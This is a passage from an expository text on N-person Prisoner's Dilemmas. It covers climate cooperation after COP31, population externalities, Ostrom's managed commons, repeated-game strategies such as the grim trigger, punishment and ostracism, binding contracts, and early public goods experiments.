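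*Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025) finds that, in a model where climate tipping points arrive at random, the risk of sudden and irreversible change strengthens rather than weakens the incentive to free ride, so emissions rise and coalitions shrink. A threshold helps cooperation mainly when people know where it is, as in the example of the households around the lake.

### The Paris Agreement at the end of 2026

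Almost every country joined the 2015 Paris Agreement, far more than the two or three that the simplest model predicts. But the Agreement lets each country choose its own target and does not penalise those that miss it. In a 1990s study, the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, had already asked whether treaties that nearly every country signed achieved full cooperation or only formalised what their members would have done anyway.

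The pledges suggest an answer closer to the second. If countries carry out their latest national plans in full, greenhouse gas emissions would fall by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035. The UN Environment Programme's summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts the cut needed at 45 per cent. Even with that cut, warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C before falling back to 1.5°C by 2100, because it is too late to avoid passing 1.5°C by a significant margin. *UN projections say world is losing ground* (Borenstein, 2026) reports the same UN assessment's projection that keeping the promises would lower warming in 2100 by about 0.2°C, from 2.8°C under current policies to 2.6°C.

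Emissions have not started a lasting decline. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) projects that fossil carbon dioxide emissions will fall by 0.4 per cent this year, mostly because the Iran conflict and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz reduced oil use, though a small rise is still possible. Fires and forest loss in south-east Asia more than offset this fall, so total emissions should reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes. Growth has still slowed, from 1.7 per cent a year in the previous decade to 0.3 per cent a year in the last one. It is hard to say how much of the slowdown is due to cooperation and how much to cheap solar power.

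The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026 and is due to leave the underlying UN climate convention in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). In November 2026 the annual UN climate conference, held in Antalya, ended two days late without an overall agreement. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* blames disagreements over fossil fuels. The conference works by consensus, so every country must accept a decision before any can benefit from it, which gives the least willing countries a great deal of power. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union for insisting on a reference to moving away from fossil fuels. The delegates also failed to agree on guidance for future national pledges.

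The timing of the American withdrawal doesn't fit the model, even though leaving looks like defection. The United States also left the Paris Agreement in 2020 and rejoined in 2021. The party in power had changed, but the country's exposure to climate change and the cost of cutting its emissions had hardly altered. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue that climate policy depends mainly on struggles within countries between those who would gain from it and those who would lose, such as coal companies and their workers. They find little sign that governments hold back because they worry about free riders abroad.

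That finding is consistent with the model. A player with a dominant choice has no reason to pay attention to what the others do, so we would expect a lack of interest in free riders in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The main difficulty for the model is that many governments have adopted costly policies even though others did not. According to Borenstein's report, American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, while every other large economy reduced its emissions or slowed their growth. But in the same report, the climate scientist Johan Rockström expects other countries to do less when the United States does little.

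### Too many children, or too few

Hardin used the pasture to introduce an argument about population. If every family had to live on its own resources, he thought, parents who had too many children would be unable to feed them, and the public would not need to control births. But in a welfare state other people help to pay, so parents who have another child bear only part of the cost. He also rejected appeals to conscience, because people who respond to them will have fewer children than people who don't, and if children take after their parents, each generation will have fewer conscientious people. He concluded that society would have to restrict the freedom to have children.

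In 1980, Dawes gave an example that does not involve a welfare state. He wrote that women in India would almost certainly outlive their husbands and that most could not earn a living, so they would depend on their sons in old age. Each woman therefore did best to have as many children as possible. The resulting overpopulation made old-age pensions impossible, which left all the women worse off than if they had all had small families. Dawes thought that having a large family was the best choice for individuals in most of the world, but he excluded people in affluent and Communist societies, whom he did not regard as contributing to overpopulation.

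If so, people in most of the world soon stopped acting on it. When Dawes wrote, Indian women had nearly five children each on average. They now have about two, although many old people in India still have no adequate pension and rely on their families. The UN's 2024 population projections put the world average at about 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. More than half of all countries are below 2.1, roughly the level at which a population replaces itself when few children die. The world's population was 8.2 billion in 2024, and the UN expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

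Condition (1) requires that parents do better with more children whatever other families do, and this now seems to be false for most parents. Where fewer children die, a mother doesn't need five births to be confident that a son will survive. School is expensive, and a woman who could earn a wage loses it if she stays at home. Parents bear most of these costs themselves, which Hardin underrated. He may yet be right about heredity, since families that want many children could eventually outnumber the rest, but so far birth rates have fallen for half a century. Fertility is still above four children per woman in sub-Saharan Africa, where Dawes's description fits best.

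Condition (2) requires that everyone would be better off if they all had fewer children, and the evidence on this conflicts. An extra person emits greenhouse gases and takes up land and water. Henning Bohn and Charles Stuart, in *Calculation of a Population Externality* (2015), assumed that governments limit total emissions to the best level, so that each additional person leaves a smaller allowance for everybody else. They found that the harm from a birth was large under many assumptions. *Is Less Really More?* (Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues, 2025) compared a future in which the world's population shrinks with one in which it keeps growing for two more centuries. By 2200 the second future would have billions more people, but the temperature would differ by less than a tenth of a degree.

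The disagreement is partly about timing. A change in birth rates takes decades to change population size much, and Budolfson and colleagues expect emissions per person to be far lower by then. If emissions per person stayed at today's level, the change in birth rates would have a much larger effect on total emissions. The climate damage per birth also varies by country, and it is lowest in the countries where women have the most children. An average American is responsible for roughly a hundred times as much carbon dioxide a year as an average person in Niger, where women have about six children each.

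Children also grow up to pay taxes and invent things. Wolf, Lee and colleagues (2011) estimated in *Fiscal Externalities of Becoming a Parent* that parents in the United States leave the public finances about $200,000 better off than people without children do, after allowing for schools and other public spending on the children. If benefits like this outweigh the environmental harm, the externality is positive and the dilemma is reversed. Having a child becomes the cooperative choice, and people without children are, in the technical sense, free riders on other people's children.

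A simple pension scheme shows how this could happen. Suppose that raising a child costs a parent $100,000 more than the pleasure and help the child provides are worth. As an adult, the child pays $300,000 into a fund that a million pensioners share equally. The parent's own share is 30 cents, so remaining childless is the dominant choice. Yet if all million people had a child, each would be $200,000 better off than if none did. This is the linear public goods game again, with a child as the contribution. The example leaves out the pensions that the children will later claim, which other people's children will have to fund. It also assumes that the parent has a child at a loss, but most people want at least one for its own sake, so the dilemma would apply only to children beyond the number that people want anyway.

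Dawes's Indian mothers are in the opposite position because their sons support them directly. A mother receives this support herself but shares the crowding her son causes with everyone else. A pension system spreads the support across society too. Dawes thought overpopulation prevented pensions, but a country that manages to introduce them also weakens the reason for having large families, and may eventually have too few workers to pay for them.

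Whether an extra birth does more harm than good probably depends on the country. In South Korea, where women have fewer than one child on average, it would help pay for Korean pensions but add slightly to emissions that affect everyone. Koreans might reasonably want more births while people elsewhere preferred fewer. Overpopulation was a plausible example of an N-person Prisoner's Dilemma in 1968, when the world's population was growing by 2 per cent a year, but it is a poor one for the world as a whole today.

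### Commons with rules

Hardin's later encyclopedia entry, *Tragedy of the Commons*, describes a 390-square-mile patch that appeared dark in 1974 satellite photographs of northern Africa. The patch was a fenced ranch with plenty of grass. Its owners had divided it into five parts and grazed one each year, leaving the others to recover. Outside the fence, nomads could take their herds anywhere, and the animals had stripped the ground. Hardin credits private ownership, but the fence also kept newcomers out and the owners followed a rule about where to graze, and the photographs cannot show which of these mattered.

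The political scientist Elinor Ostrom argued that groups can control who uses land and how, without dividing it into private property. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she collected cases of pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems that local people had managed together, some of them for centuries. She objected mainly that Hardin had described land with no owner and no rules, whereas most historical commons belonged to a specific group whose members decided who could use what.

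One of her examples, from research by the anthropologist Robert Netting, is the Swiss village of Törbel. The villagers owned their grain fields and hay meadows privately but shared the high summer pasture. A regulation of 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows there than he could feed over the winter. Since the winter hay came from private meadows, farmers could not add animals just because the summer grass was free. Newcomers who bought land in the village did not automatically get the right to use the pasture. A local official fined people who sent too many cows and kept half of the fines, which gave him an incentive to enforce the rule.

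Fishermen at Alanya, along the coast from Antalya, devised a rule much more recently. In the early 1970s about a hundred of them were quarrelling, sometimes violently, over the best places to set their nets. After a decade of trial and error they agreed to list the sites and draw lots for them each September. Each boat moves one site east every day until January, and then the boats move back west, so that everyone gets a turn at the best places. A fisherman who arrives at a good site and finds it taken will complain, and the others will support him because they could be next. The system takes few resources to run. Because it allocates sites but does not limit the catch, it is better evidence that users can end a wasteful contest than that they can prevent overfishing.

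Ostrom also described users who failed. Two other Turkish fisheries, at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, had more fishermen with more varied equipment, and they did not agree on effective limits. From such comparisons she drew up a list of features that long-lasting commons tend to share, including clear boundaries, rules that suit local conditions, and monitors who answer to the users. She had chosen many of her cases because they had lasted, so she could not tell how often people try to manage a commons and fail. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) later reviewed 91 studies and found that these features were generally associated with success, although those studies may also over-represent striking cases.

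Ostrom's evidence refutes Hardin's claim that freedom in a commons must bring ruin if "commons" means any shared resource, but not the narrower claim that people will overuse a resource when anyone may take as much as they like. Hardin accepted this distinction in 1998, when he wrote that his most serious mistake had been to leave out the word "unmanaged". His earlier article had offered a choice between private property and state control, but Törbel's pasture was not managed in either way.

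The lesson is harder to apply to the atmosphere. Nobody can stop a country from using it, there are too many users for them all to know one another, and a government that emits too much is not confronted directly by its neighbours, as a fisherman who takes another's spot is. Ostrom thought that cities, regions and groups of countries should start with their own agreements instead of waiting for a single treaty. Births are different because parents bear so much of the burden themselves. In Törbel, where the land could support only so many households, people married late or not at all, spaced their children widely and often emigrated, and the village did not need to limit family size as it limited cows.

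## Repeated play, penalties and binding agreements

The standard argument for defection assumes that people meet only once and cannot enforce agreements. Neither assumption held in Törbel, where villagers shared their pasture every summer and fined anyone who sent too many cows.

### Cooperating until somebody defects

Suppose the same N players play the dilemma repeatedly, and each learns after every round how many of the others cooperated. A player using the grim trigger strategy cooperates until anyone defects, then defects in every later round.

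Let w be what a dollar in the next round is worth to a player now. It is below 1 if players are impatient or the game may end. If players are perfectly patient and each round has a one in ten chance of being the last, w is 0.9.

If the others all use the grim trigger, a player who always cooperates receives C(N) in every round, which is worth

C(N) + wC(N) + w²C(N) + … = C(N)/(1 − w).

A player who defects receives D(N − 1) once and D(0) from then on:

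D(N − 1) + wD(0)/(1 − w).

Cooperating is at least as good if

w ≥ [D(N − 1) − C(N)] / [D(N − 1) − D(0)].

In the chip game this is (2 − 1)/(2 − 0), or one half, so three patient players can keep choosing blue if there is at least an even chance of another round. The threat is credible because once everybody defects, nobody gains by cooperating alone.

The political theorist Taylor (1987) finds the same threshold in *The Possibility of Cooperation* for a version of tit-for-tat in which a player cooperates if at least n others did so in the previous round. For all the players to cooperate, at least some of them must cooperate only if everyone else does. If they would all tolerate one defector, any one of them could defect and lose nothing by it.

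Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Universal defection is still an equilibrium, and so are many outcomes between that and full cooperation. Game theorists call this result the folk theorem. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) uses the grim trigger to prove it for any number of players who observe one another perfectly and are patient enough. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) point out that players may disagree about which equilibrium they want.

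### Why patience is not the main problem

How the threshold changes with group size depends on the harm each defection does. For the game of fines with d = 2 and L = 1, as in the chip game, it is

(2N − 3) / [3(N − 1)],

which never exceeds two thirds. If each red chip instead costs every player $1 in a group of any size, the threshold is 1/(N − 1) and falls as the group grows, because a larger group has more cooperation to lose.

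| Players | Weight needed if players share a $3 fine | Weight needed if every player pays $1 | Average number of rounds until somebody defects by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 34 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 1.6 |

The last column assumes that each player who means to cooperate defects by accident 1 per cent of the time. A hundred players using the grim trigger would usually stop cooperating within two rounds. Mistakes also weaken the threat, since a defector has little to lose if cooperation is about to collapse anyway. With the shared fine, the grim trigger is no longer an equilibrium for 42 or more players, however patient they are.

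A shorter punishment does less damage. Taylor doubts that people would believe a threat to punish for ever, and considers strategies that return to cooperation after a fixed number of rounds. In the chip game, two rounds of universal defection are enough to deter a player if w is at least 0.62, and three rounds if w is at least 0.54.

Delayed reactions also make cooperation harder to sustain. If the others in the chip game take four rounds to react, a defector collects $2 in each of those rounds, and w must be at least 0.84. Taylor notes that such delays are common with real public goods, because people have to be trained and equipment bought before anyone can change their behavior.

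### When only some players cooperate

A group can also sustain cooperation while everyone outside it defects. If m players each cooperate as long as the other m − 1 do, the weight they need is

[D(m − 1) − C(m)] / [D(m − 1) − D(0)].

In Dawes's ten-player game, with its $100 gain and $120 fine, this fraction is 0.81 for all ten players and 0.92 for nine. For eight it is more than 1, so no amount of patience is enough. The fraction is below 1 exactly when C(m) is greater than D(0), that is, when m is at least k, the smallest number of cooperators who can gain.

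When nine players cooperate and one defects, each cooperator gets $8 a round and the defector gets $108. Everyone would like to be the defector, and any of the ten players could be. Taylor concludes that the repeated dilemma can contain a game of Chicken, in which players try to commit themselves to defecting before the others do. He does not think the theory can predict who will win.

### Mistakes, tolerance and poor information

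*Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas* examines a more forgiving rule, under which players cooperate only after a round in which everybody did the same thing. After a single defection, everyone defects once and then returns to cooperating. In the public goods game with four players, $10 each and a multiplier of 2, a defector gains $5 and loses $10 in the next round, so the rule works if w is at least one half. But it still suits small groups best. If a hundred players each do the opposite of what they intend 1 per cent of the time, they will intend to cooperate in only about 37 per cent of rounds.

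Players could instead ignore a few defections, but then selfish players can defect up to the limit without any response. In 1988 the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled this choice for groups formed at random from a large population. They found that reciprocity was very unlikely to spread in large groups. If a tenth of the population will cooperate only when everyone else in their group does, such a person has a one in ten chance of being paired with another, but a one in a billion chance of being placed with nine others in a group of ten. More tolerant cooperators would be in suitable groups more often, but would also support more free riders.

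*Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game* (2021) shows that occasional mistakes can stabilise cooperation by exposing the difference between strict and lenient cooperators. Without mistakes, the two behave alike, so nothing stops lenient cooperators from becoming common and making defection profitable. This helps a group that already cooperates, but it doesn't explain how cooperators become common in the first place. *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation* shows that cooperative strategies that can resist every possible rival become rarer as groups grow, although remembering more of the past helps.

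So far the players have known how many of the others cooperated. Taylor thinks that the difficulty of monitoring is the main reason large groups find conditional cooperation harder. According to a condition in *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), if others detect a defection with probability p, the trigger works when

D(N − 1) − C(N) ≤ p × [w/(1 − w)] × [C(N) − D(0)].

When p falls from 1 to 0.1 in the chip game, the required weight rises from 0.5 to 0.91.

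Residents of a city might see only a reading of the total smog. One car changes that reading by less than the wind does, so they cannot tell whether one more person drove. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) proves that if each player's effect on such noisy signals vanishes as the group grows, equilibrium play in every round comes close to the equilibrium of a single round, which in an N-person Prisoner's Dilemma is for everyone to defect.

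More precise information can reverse this result. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) measure how much information per player the players' signals provide about their actions. Cooperation is impossible if this amount is much smaller than the discount rate, the rate at which players mark down future payoffs. Cooperation becomes possible again if there is enough information per player and it can be used to tell defectors from cooperators. A larger group therefore needs more information in total, but a single smog reading provides no more for a million people than for ten.

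### Punishing defectors without punishing everyone else

The grim trigger punishes everybody for one person's defection, but a milder response can be too weak to deter it. In proportional tit-for-tat, which Hilbe and colleagues recommend for large groups, a player cooperates with a probability equal to the share of the others who cooperated in the previous round. Suppose a hundred players have $10 each and the multiplier is 2. A defector gains $9.80. Each of the other 99 then becomes about 1 per cent less likely to contribute, so together they withhold $10 on average, which costs the defector 20 cents. Contributions stay lower in later rounds too, but w must be about 0.99 for the defector's losses to outweigh the gain. In the same game, the grim trigger deters defection with a w of only 0.49, because it ends everyone's gains from cooperation.

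Hilbe and colleagues show that an alliance can control the payoffs of others in larger groups than a single player can. With a multiplier of 2, a single player can choose a strategy that fixes the average payoff of the others, whatever they do, but only in groups of up to four. In a group of a hundred, this takes an alliance of 34. The allies must agree on a strategy and keep to it, which is itself a cooperation problem.

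Sugaya and Wolitzky consider large populations in which some people always defect. Cooperation among the rest then requires a way to keep defectors' payoffs below the average, because otherwise the rational players will defect too.

Reputation can be used to target defectors, but less precisely in groups than in pairs. In pairwise interactions, a player can refuse to help a known defector and still help others. In a public goods game, a contribution helps the whole group, so a player can withhold help from a defector only by withholding it from everyone. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) finds that stable cooperation in groups follows the rule "all good, help; one bad, halt", so one person with a bad reputation can stop good players from helping one another.

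People can avoid this problem if they also deal with each other one to one. In *Think global, act local*, Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues (2016) ran a public goods game in groups that averaged 39 people. After each round, participants played a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma with each of their two neighbours on a ring. These games let neighbours punish low contributors, which the whole group could not have done directly without harming itself. Participants cooperated less with neighbours who had given little to the group, and low contributors gave more after both neighbours defected against them.

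### A known last round

If the players know that the game will end after ten rounds, the argument for conditional cooperation fails. In the tenth round of the chip game nobody can punish a red chip later, so red is dominant. The players therefore know in the ninth round that all three will choose red in the tenth whatever happens, so a red chip in the ninth will not be punished either. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round and so on back to the first. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989), in *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism*, describe the last round as the first domino. A game with a random end has no known last round from which to start this reasoning, even if it lasts only ten rounds on average.

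The argument requires players to be very confident that they will all choose selfishly and rationally in every later round. In 1982 the economist David Kreps and colleagues showed that cooperation can last until near the end of a two-player game if there is a small chance that the other player always reciprocates it. A selfish player then has reason to pretend to be such a person. *Institutionalize Reciprocity to Overcome the Public Goods Provision Problem* contrasts the success of reciprocity in two-player experiments with its record in larger groups, where a player must form beliefs about many people.

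*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) changes the definition of equilibrium instead. It assumes that players follow the grim trigger with the same probability in every round, so they can't be unreliable only in the last one. A player who becomes slightly less reliable therefore also risks defecting early, which would forfeit many rounds of cooperation. Under this definition, cooperation in the chip game survives even when players know which round is last, provided there are at least three rounds. The assumption suits people who act from habit, but anybody who can count the rounds can treat the last one differently, which is enough for the unravelling argument to apply.

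### Penalties and who pays for them

A fine for defecting removes the dilemma if it is greater than D(m) − C(m + 1) for every m, because cooperating is then dominant. The fine has to be more than $1 in the chip game and more than $88 in Dawes's ten-player game. If the authorities catch only one defector in twenty, the fine in the chip game has to be more than $20.

A fine that covers only some of these differences can produce a different game. In Hofstadter's game with twenty players, defecting gains $19 if nobody else cooperates and $1 more for each other person who does. A fine of $30.50 deters defection when up to eleven others cooperate, but not when twelve or more do. The game becomes Chicken, in which twelve players cooperate and eight choose to defect and pay the fine.

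Fines also cost money to impose. Suppose that, in a repeated chip game, a player can spend 50 cents to fine someone who chose red, and that this person then chooses blue in the next round. The punisher gains $1 from the switch, and so does the third player, who spent nothing. With three players, punishing is worthwhile even if only one player does it. In Eugene, a resident who confronts a driver risks an unpleasant argument to remove only one car's exhaust from the city's air. Punishment is then a public good, and the residents face a second dilemma about who should provide it. As *When Punishment Pays* points out, people who leave the punishing to others do better.

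Biologists and economists use the term "second-order free riders" for people who cooperate but never punish defectors. In the model in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026), a punisher contributes to the pool and also gives up some of its own payoff to fine every defector in the group. The return on contributions can vary with the mix of strategies, and the paper examines when this protects punishers from cooperators who keep that payoff by not punishing.

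Second-order free riding is often less damaging than the original kind. Contributors give something up in every round, while punishers do so only when somebody defects, so punishing takes little from them in a group that already cooperates. In *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) argue that earlier models overstated the burden of punishing by requiring punishers to act against every free rider. In their simulations, where punishers did not have to act every time and free riders could learn to cooperate, modest punishment sustained a good deal of cooperation.

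The usual remedy for the second dilemma is an institution that collects money in advance and pays somebody to punish. *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* (2024) models an institution that some players support. In one version with groups of ten, supporters needed to make up 24 per cent of the population to spread among defectors, but 51 per cent to spread among cooperators who did not support the institution. If the institution did not properly punish these cooperators, they displaced its supporters while defectors were rare, and then defectors took over.

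Thomas Hobbes's argument for the state is the best-known version of this remedy. Hobbes argued that everyone prefers peace to a war of all against all, but nobody has a reason to show restraint alone, so they all need a government strong enough to compel them. Taylor wrote *The Possibility of Cooperation* to challenge that argument. The results on conditional cooperation show that people can sometimes cooperate without a state. But Taylor concedes that groups of intermediate size usually need sanctions in addition to conditional cooperation, though not necessarily from a central authority.

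### Experiments with punishment

In *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner (1992) had groups of eight share a resource that they could overuse, like a fishery. Without communication or fines, the groups earned 21 per cent of the highest possible return. When players could pay a fee to fine one another, this rose to 37 per cent, but only 9 per cent was left after deducting the fees and fines. Groups that could talk once and then chose to adopt their own system of fines earned 93 per cent, or 90 per cent after these costs. Because these groups had also talked and chosen to have fines, their success cannot be credited to the fines alone.

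In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter used the linear public goods game with groups of four and a return of 40 cents per dollar. Players saw what each member had contributed and could then spend money to reduce the earnings of individual members. In groups that stayed together for ten rounds, average contributions were about 38 per cent without punishment and 85 per cent with it. When the groups changed every round, the figures were about 19 and 58 per cent.

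People who care only about their own money would not have punished strangers they were unlikely to meet again, since the benefit went to the strangers' later partners. Many real people are willing to pay to punish free riders, so the second dilemma seems weaker among them than in theory. But punishment costs both sides money, and over ten rounds it can use up much of the gain from cooperation. Gächter and colleagues later found that groups that played fifty rounds earned more with punishment than without it, because after a while they rarely had to use it.

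Some people punish cooperators. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a similar experiment with 1,120 participants in 16 cities. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 5.7 out of 20 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston. In some cities people punished high contributors almost as much as free riders, and contributions there rose little or not at all. One possible motive is revenge, since people who had been punished could guess that high contributors had punished them.

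Another possible motive is dislike of people who don't do what most others do. Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024), in *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*, tested this in a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma by changing how often participants' partners cooperated. Participants punished cooperators more when cooperation was common, the opposite of what would happen if they were punishing nonconformity. The experiment did not involve groups, where a generous member can make the others look mean.

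These experiments differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which differences matter. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) varied 14 features of the game at once, including the number of rounds and whether players could chat, and ran each version with and without punishment. Punishment generally raised contributions, but it did not always leave groups better off. Its effect on earnings ranged from a gain of 43 per cent to a loss of 44 per cent, and the best predictor of that effect was whether players could communicate.

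### Ostracism

Expelling a defector harms only that person directly, but it can leave the group worse off. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen begin with a parable about a tribe that hunts together. A lazy hunter argues that the others won't expel him because they will all have more meat if he joins tomorrow's hunt, but they expel him anyway.

Their model explains why this can be rational even when everybody knows which round will be the last. Before each round, any member can vote to exclude any other, and one vote is enough. All the members defect in the last round, so nobody loses by excluding a person who defected in the round before. This makes the threat of exclusion credible, so people cooperate in the next-to-last round. In earlier rounds the group does lose by excluding a member, but anyone who fails to vote against a defector is excluded in turn. This gives members a reason to punish, which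 removes the second dilemma, and cooperation can last until the final round.

This result depends heavily on several assumptions. Members lose nothing by voting, everyone knows who defected, and being excluded hurts a member more than cooperating does. Members must also prefer to belong to the group even when everyone in it defects. A professional body can satisfy these conditions, since a lawyer who is struck off loses a living, but Eugene cannot stop a driver from breathing its air. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen add that ostracism can enforce rules that leave everyone worse off, because members who object to a rule can be expelled as easily as those who shirk.

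In *Cooperation under the Threat of Expulsion in a Public Goods Experiment* (2005), Matthias Cinyabuguma, Talbot Page and Louis Putterman let group members vote to expel one another. Contributions rose to nearly 100 per cent, and the group earned significantly more than without expulsion. Voting was free, whereas players in Fehr and Gächter's experiment had to pay to fine one another.

### Putting it to a vote

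By condition (2), everyone would vote for universal cooperation over universal defection. In his 1971 article, Russell Hardin proved the stronger result that universal cooperation is a Condorcet choice, meaning that it would win an election against any other outcome that could realistically come about.

Hardin's result depends on the restriction to realistic outcomes. Suppose nine people have $10 each and the multiplier is 1.5. If they all contribute, each ends up with $15. But five of them could vote for a rule that made only the other four contribute. The five would then have $16.67 each and the four would have $6.67. The four would never accept this outcome freely, since they could keep their $10 by refusing, so the restriction rules it out, but a majority with the power to tax might impose it.

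In *Institutional Solutions to the N-Prisoners' Dilemma*, Orbell and Wilson (1978) studied majority rule in a nine-person game and found that voting leads to the highest total payoff if a player who cooperates loses less than half of what the others gain in total. If the player loses more than half, majority rule has no equilibrium. In the public goods game with nine players, this threshold is a multiplier of 1.8. With a multiplier of 1.5, a majority of five can exploit the other four, but it can lose a later vote to a new majority that shifts the burden again.

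A constitution could prevent this by allowing votes only on rules that treat everybody alike. People would then choose between everyone contributing and nobody contributing, and they would unanimously choose the former. With or without this restriction, the vote only chooses the rule. Each person would still do better by not contributing, so somebody must be able to enforce it.

### Contracts that depend on other people's signatures

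People who refuse to contribute alone may be willing to sign a contract that binds them only if enough others sign. Suppose the three players in the chip game can sign a contract to choose blue or pay a large fine. It takes effect only if all three sign. If the other two have signed, a player who signs gets $1 and one who refuses gets nothing, because the contract lapses and everyone chooses red. If either of the others has refused, signing makes no difference, so signing is never worse than refusing and is better when the other two sign.

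Requiring unanimity lets one person block the contract. If each player is independently 99 per cent likely to sign, ten players will all sign about 90 per cent of the time, but a hundred will all sign only about 37 per cent of the time.

A lower threshold avoids this but encourages free riding. In Dawes's ten-player game, suppose the contract takes effect with nine signatures. If eight others have signed, the next player gains $8 by signing. If nine others have signed, the last player gets $20 by signing and $108 by refusing. Each player wants to be the one who stays out, but if two hold out, nobody gains. The Paris Agreement had a clause of this kind and took effect once at least 55 countries with at least 55 per cent of the world's emissions had joined.

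The economist Alexander Tabarrok (1998) proposed a way to make signing better in every case. An organiser promises each signer a small payment if the contract fails. In the chip game, the organiser might pay each signer 10 cents if fewer than three players sign, and charge each player 20 cents if all three do. A signer then gets 10 cents instead of nothing when the contract fails, and 80 cents instead of nothing when signing completes it. The organiser needs enough money to make the promise believable.

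All these contracts require someone to count the signatures and a court or similar body to hold signers to their word. Crowdfunding sites do both cheaply by taking backers' card details and charging them only if pledges reach a target. This works for pledges of money, but a promise not to drive is harder to enforce.

### Losing contracts and shared payoffs

Fligler proposes "losing contracts", in which players agree before the game to give up part of their own payoff if they defect. Nobody else receives what they lose. In the bank robber example, both robbers sign an agreement that anyone who confesses will serve six extra years.

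| | Partner stays silent | Partner confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Years served by a robber who stays silent** | 1 | 10 |
| **Years served by a robber who confesses** | 6 | 11 |

Staying silent is now the dominant strategy, and each robber serves one year. The extra sentence must be longer than five years, the most a robber could save by confessing. Nobody confesses in equilibrium, so nobody serves the extra sentence. The same rule sets the penalty for any number of players, so they only have to negotiate whether to sign. In the chip game, the penalty would be a little more than $1.

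Destroying a fine, instead of paying it to someone else, guards against defection by groups. In Dawes's ten-player game, two players who defect together gain $76 each. If each had to pay a fine to the other, the fines would cancel and both would keep their gain. If the money is destroyed, any fine above $76 deters the pair, and a fine above $88 also deters a lone defector.

If a contract takes effect only when everyone signs, signing is weakly dominant, not strictly dominant as Fligler claims, because a signature makes no difference when somebody else has refused. A player who expects someone else to refuse is therefore indifferent between signing and not signing.

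Losing contracts also need an enforcer whom the players cannot persuade to waive the penalty. Once somebody has defected, destroying that person's money helps nobody, and the group might prefer to split it. The players could each pay a deposit to an outsider who is bound to destroy the deposit of anyone who defects, but the outsider must be able to see who defected and must refuse bribes. The robbers would need a prosecutor willing to add six years to the sentence of anyone who helped the prosecution.

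Willis and colleagues suggest that players commit themselves to sharing their payoffs. In the chip game, choosing blue costs a player $1 and brings the other two $1 each. If each player keeps half of his or her winnings or losses and divides the rest equally between the other two, a player who chooses blue loses 50 cents and gains 50 cents from the others' winnings. If players keep less than half, blue is dominant.

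With parallel payoff lines, the largest share that players can keep is b/d. This is 12 per cent in Dawes's ten-player game, but only 2 per cent in a public goods game with a hundred players and a multiplier of 2. An enforcer of such a contract would need to know only what everyone earned, not who cooperated. Earnings are easier to measure when they are wages or profits than when they include clean air, but people who keep only 2 per cent of their earnings have a strong reason to hide the rest.

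## How people behave in experiments

Many people cooperate in experiments on the N-person Prisoner's Dilemma, though fewer do so as the rounds go by. If people cared only about money and understood the payoffs, they should all defect in a single round. If they also expected one another to reason this way, they should defect in every round of a game with a known last round.

Experimenters mostly use two designs. In a binary game, such as the chip game, each player either cooperates or defects, and experimenters report the share of players who cooperate. In the linear public goods game, players can contribute any part of their money, and experimenters report the average percentage contributed. These two figures are not directly comparable, because an average contribution of 50 per cent could mean that everybody gave half or that half the players gave everything and the rest gave nothing.

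*Public Goods* (Ledyard, 1993) surveys the early experiments. When four strangers play the public goods game once with a multiplier of 2, they typically contribute 40 to 60 per cent of their money.

### Contributions by strangers

In *Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?*, Marwell and Ames (1981) report twelve versions of a public goods experiment that they ran by post and telephone. In the basic version, 32 high-school students each had 225 tokens. A token earned one cent if the student kept it, or 2.2 cents if the student put it in a group fund, supposedly shared with 79 others. Contributors therefore got back less than a thirtieth of a cent for each cent they gave up. The students had at least a day to think about it, and they contributed 42 per cent of their tokens.

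Marwell and Ames had asked experts on public goods what would happen. Five of the six who made predictions thought that economic theory implied people would contribute nothing or almost nothing. The experts' own guesses averaged about 20 per cent.

| Version | Average contribution |
|---|---|
| Basic | 42% |
| Players with experience of an earlier version, tokens worth twice as much | 47% |
| Tokens worth five times as much | 28–35% |
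| New graduate students in economics, tokens worth twice as much | 20% |
| Future neighbours in a student dormitory, fund paid out to individuals | 43% |
| Future neighbours in a student dormitory, fund spent on something for their floor | 84% |

The dormitory result surprised Marwell and Ames. They had expected people to contribute less if they couldn't spend their share as they liked, but contributions almost doubled. The low figure for economists became famous, although it comes from only 32 people and does not show whether studying economics makes people selfish or selfish people choose economics.

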